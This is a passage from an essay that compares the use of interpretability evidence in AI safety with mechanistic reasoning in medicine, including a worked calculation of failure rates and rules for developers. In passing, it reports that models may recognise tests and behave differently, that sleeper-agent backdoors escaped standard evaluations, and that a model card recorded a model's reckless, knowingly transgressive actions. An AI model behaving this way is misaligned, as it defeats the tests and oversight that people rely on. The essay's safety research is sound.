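| Attribution faithfulness | Check whether the parts that a method scores as important have large effects when researchers alter them | GRADE panels lower a rating if a study measured only a surrogate endpoint |
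| Completeness | Count how many prompts the identified parts have a meaningful effect on | EBM+ reviewers ask whether a mechanism can account for the whole effect |
| Stability | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds, settings and wordings | IARC looks for agreement between several experimental systems |
| Causal validity | Remove the parts, then remove everything else | OECD assessors ask whether blocking one event stops the later ones |
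| Human interpretability | See whether people predict new outputs better with the explanation than without it | Researchers test whether GRADE helps raters agree |

For causal validity, Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{score without the parts}}{\text{normal score}}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with only those parts}}{\text{normal score}}$$

In a made-up example, a model normally refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. It refuses 18 when researchers disable a certain set of parts, and 63 when they disable everything else. The necessity of those parts is then 0.8 and their sufficiency is 0.7.

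Parts of a model can be important even if their necessity score is low. The three attention heads that help GPT-2 choose the right name would score only 0.11, because other heads compensate for their removal.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to define the behaviour and the criteria for success before starting, compare their method with simple alternatives such as random directions in the activations, and report results on all five dimensions, including failures. They admit that nobody yet knows what score is good enough and that testing all five takes substantial resources.

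The framework also has no equivalent of the separate EBM+ table for extrapolation. Most of its scores are averages over a chosen set of prompts. Rewording the prompts tests a claim only slightly beyond that set, so the claim could score perfectly on all five dimensions and still fail on a different kind of request.

### An argument with four links

An argument that good test results will hold on new inputs would need the four links below. They are inferred from the medical cases, not taken from a published standard.

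| What the developer must show | Medical precedent | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well on the tested inputs | Trials of seizure drugs in adults | Many representative tests, with checks on whether the model recognises them as tests |
| Mechanism M produces that behaviour | D-limonene didn't promote kidney tumours in male rats that lacked the protein α2u-globulin | The behaviour disappears without M and returns with it, and researchers have looked for backups |
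| M also operates on the untested inputs | Chloride transport in cells with a rare cystic fibrosis mutation | Measurements of M on a sample of the new inputs, preferably at a late stage |
| Nothing else there overrides M | Vemurafenib blocked BRAF in bowel cancer, but EGFR restarted the signal | Attacks designed to get past M, and searches for other mechanisms that affect the same behaviour |

The first link is ordinary behavioural evaluation. It is weaker if the model recognises tests, because the mechanism behind its good behaviour may then operate only in tests. Anthropic's analysis suggests that a model can recognise a test without any mention of it in its output.

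For the second link, researchers have to exclude other explanations that fit the same results. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained to do a kind of algebra. One team explained how the networks worked in 2023, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both teams' explanations were incomplete. Rival explanations can make the same predictions for every tested input but different ones for untested inputs, so the most useful experiments are on inputs where their predictions differ.

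Many findings also come from a simpler stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. A stand-in can reproduce the model's activations by a different computation, so Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a deception circuit in the stand-in doesn't show that the model has none. Toxicologists studying aflatoxin had a similar problem when they used human cells in a dish in place of a human liver.

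The third link raises the problem of the extrapolator's circle, so measuring M on a new input is mainly useful when the output is slow or hard to judge. Researchers can measure M on a sample of new inputs and extend the result to the rest of that class. But the sample has to resemble the inputs the model will receive, and attackers look for inputs where the result doesn't hold.

The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because a mechanism that could override M might never operate on the tested inputs, and even careful experiments on those inputs would then miss it. Barez and colleagues cite research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour that standard evaluations missed but that later researchers could detect from the activations. This is encouraging, but those researchers knew that others had planted the behaviour, whereas a developer checking an ordinary model doesn't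 know whether there is anything to find.

### How sure would a developer have to be?

An invented example shows which part of this argument matters most. A developer runs 3,000 independent tests on one kind of input and finds no failures. The highest failure rate compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.1%. The developer now wants to release the model for a new kind of input. Suppose the failure rate there is also 0.1% if the same mechanism governs the model's behaviour and nothing overrides it, but 20% otherwise. If $c$ is the developer's confidence that the mechanism carries over in this way, the expected failure rate is

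$$c \times 0.1\% + (1-c) \times 20\%$$

With 95% confidence, it is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate that the tests seemed to support. The table shows how this figure changes if the developer becomes more confident or runs ten times as many tests, again without a failure.

| Confidence that the mechanism carries over | Expected failure rate after 3,000 tests | Expected failure rate after 30,000 tests |
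|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.20% | 0.11% |

At 95% confidence, another 27,000 tests of the old kind would barely lower the expected failure rate, because nearly all the expected failures come from the possibility that the mechanism doesn't carry over. To get that rate down to 0.2% with the original tests, the developer would need to be about 99.5% confident that the last three links all hold. If each link could fail separately, the developer would need to be about 99.8% sure of each.

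The 20% failure rate without the mechanism matters as much as the confidence. If that rate were only 2%, 95% confidence would bring the expected rate down to about 0.2%. A developer who can't learn more about the mechanism can still reduce the risk by limiting what happens when it fails, for example with a second safeguard. The expected rate of 1.1% in this example is also an average of two possibilities, and the rate users would experience is either 0.1% or 20%.

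A few direct tests on the new inputs would settle the matter much faster. If the failure rate there were 20%, the chance of 20 random tests all coming out clean would be

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

So 20 clean tests would raise the developer's confidence from 95% to about 99.9%. The medical equivalent would have been a small trial of benoxaprofen in elderly patients. Internal evidence is worth the trouble mainly when such direct tests aren't available. Developers may not know what the new inputs will look like, people may be unable to judge the outputs, or the model may detect the tests. The failures may also occur only on inputs that a random sample would miss.

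### Rules that follow from the medical cases

Developers can apply several lessons from medicine now, even without a complete safety argument. How well these lessons work for AI needs further testing.

- **Write predictions down first.** Leibovici's prayer trial is hard to judge partly because it is unclear whether he chose the outcomes in advance. People also explained why BRAF inhibitors fail in bowel cancer only after the drugs had failed. If researchers think they know why a model refuses harmful requests, they should predict which new requests it will refuse before running them, and decide what result would count against their explanation. He and colleagues have shown that registering such claims in advance is practical.
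- **Check the stages likeliest to differ.** This is the idea behind comparative process tracing, and TGN1412 is a reminder of what can happen when researchers compare the wrong stage. If a developer has studied refusal in short English conversations, it makes more sense to look next at other languages and long tasks with tools than at reworded English requests. A new version of the model also needs a fresh check.
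- **Use internals to warn before using them to reassure.** What doctors knew about benoxaprofen was enough to raise doubts about the usual dose in elderly patients, but not to show that any particular dose was safe. Warnings can do harm too, as with beta-blockers in heart failure, so a warning should normally lead to a closer look. Anthropic's probe works this way when it passes a conversation to a second model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internals indicated awareness that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. That is a reason to investigate those actions, but the absence of such a signal wouldn't show that other actions were acceptable.
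- **Keep claims narrow.** The FDA did this with ivacaftor and the seizure drugs, and Barez and colleagues recommend the same restraint for AI. If researchers examined only the components with the top 10% of importance scores, they should report that they found no deception circuit among those components, and not that the model has none.
- **Monitor after release.** Researchers discovered the limits of tecovirimat only when an outbreak let them test it in patients. Tools for reading or steering a model can also stop working without any error message, so developers have to check the tools on live data as well as the model. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

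### Can anyone meet this standard yet?

Probably nobody can establish all four links for a leading general-purpose model today. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of tool for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and they consider such training intractable for the largest models. They also cite a study in which automated agents that audit models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations. Developers may ignore a standard they can't meet. Requiring them to meet it before release could also delay useful systems and the real-world experience that would help researchers improve them.

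But this standard applies only to the claim that internal evidence shows a model is safe on untested inputs. Developers can release a model without making that claim if they rely on behavioural tests, restrict the tools the model can use, and monitor it after release. Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be free to release AI services that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes uses. Doctors likewise relied on evidence other than mechanism when they used aspirin. Partial internal evidence can also be useful. In the invented example, raising confidence from 90% to 99% cuts the expected failure rate from 2.1% to 0.3%.

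This reply is weakest where the other safeguards are weak too. A developer may have no good evidence of any kind about a rare, severe failure that tests can't reveal and monitoring might catch too late. The developer then has to treat the risk as unknown and decide whether the model's benefits justify accepting it, or keep the model out of situations where that failure would do serious harm.
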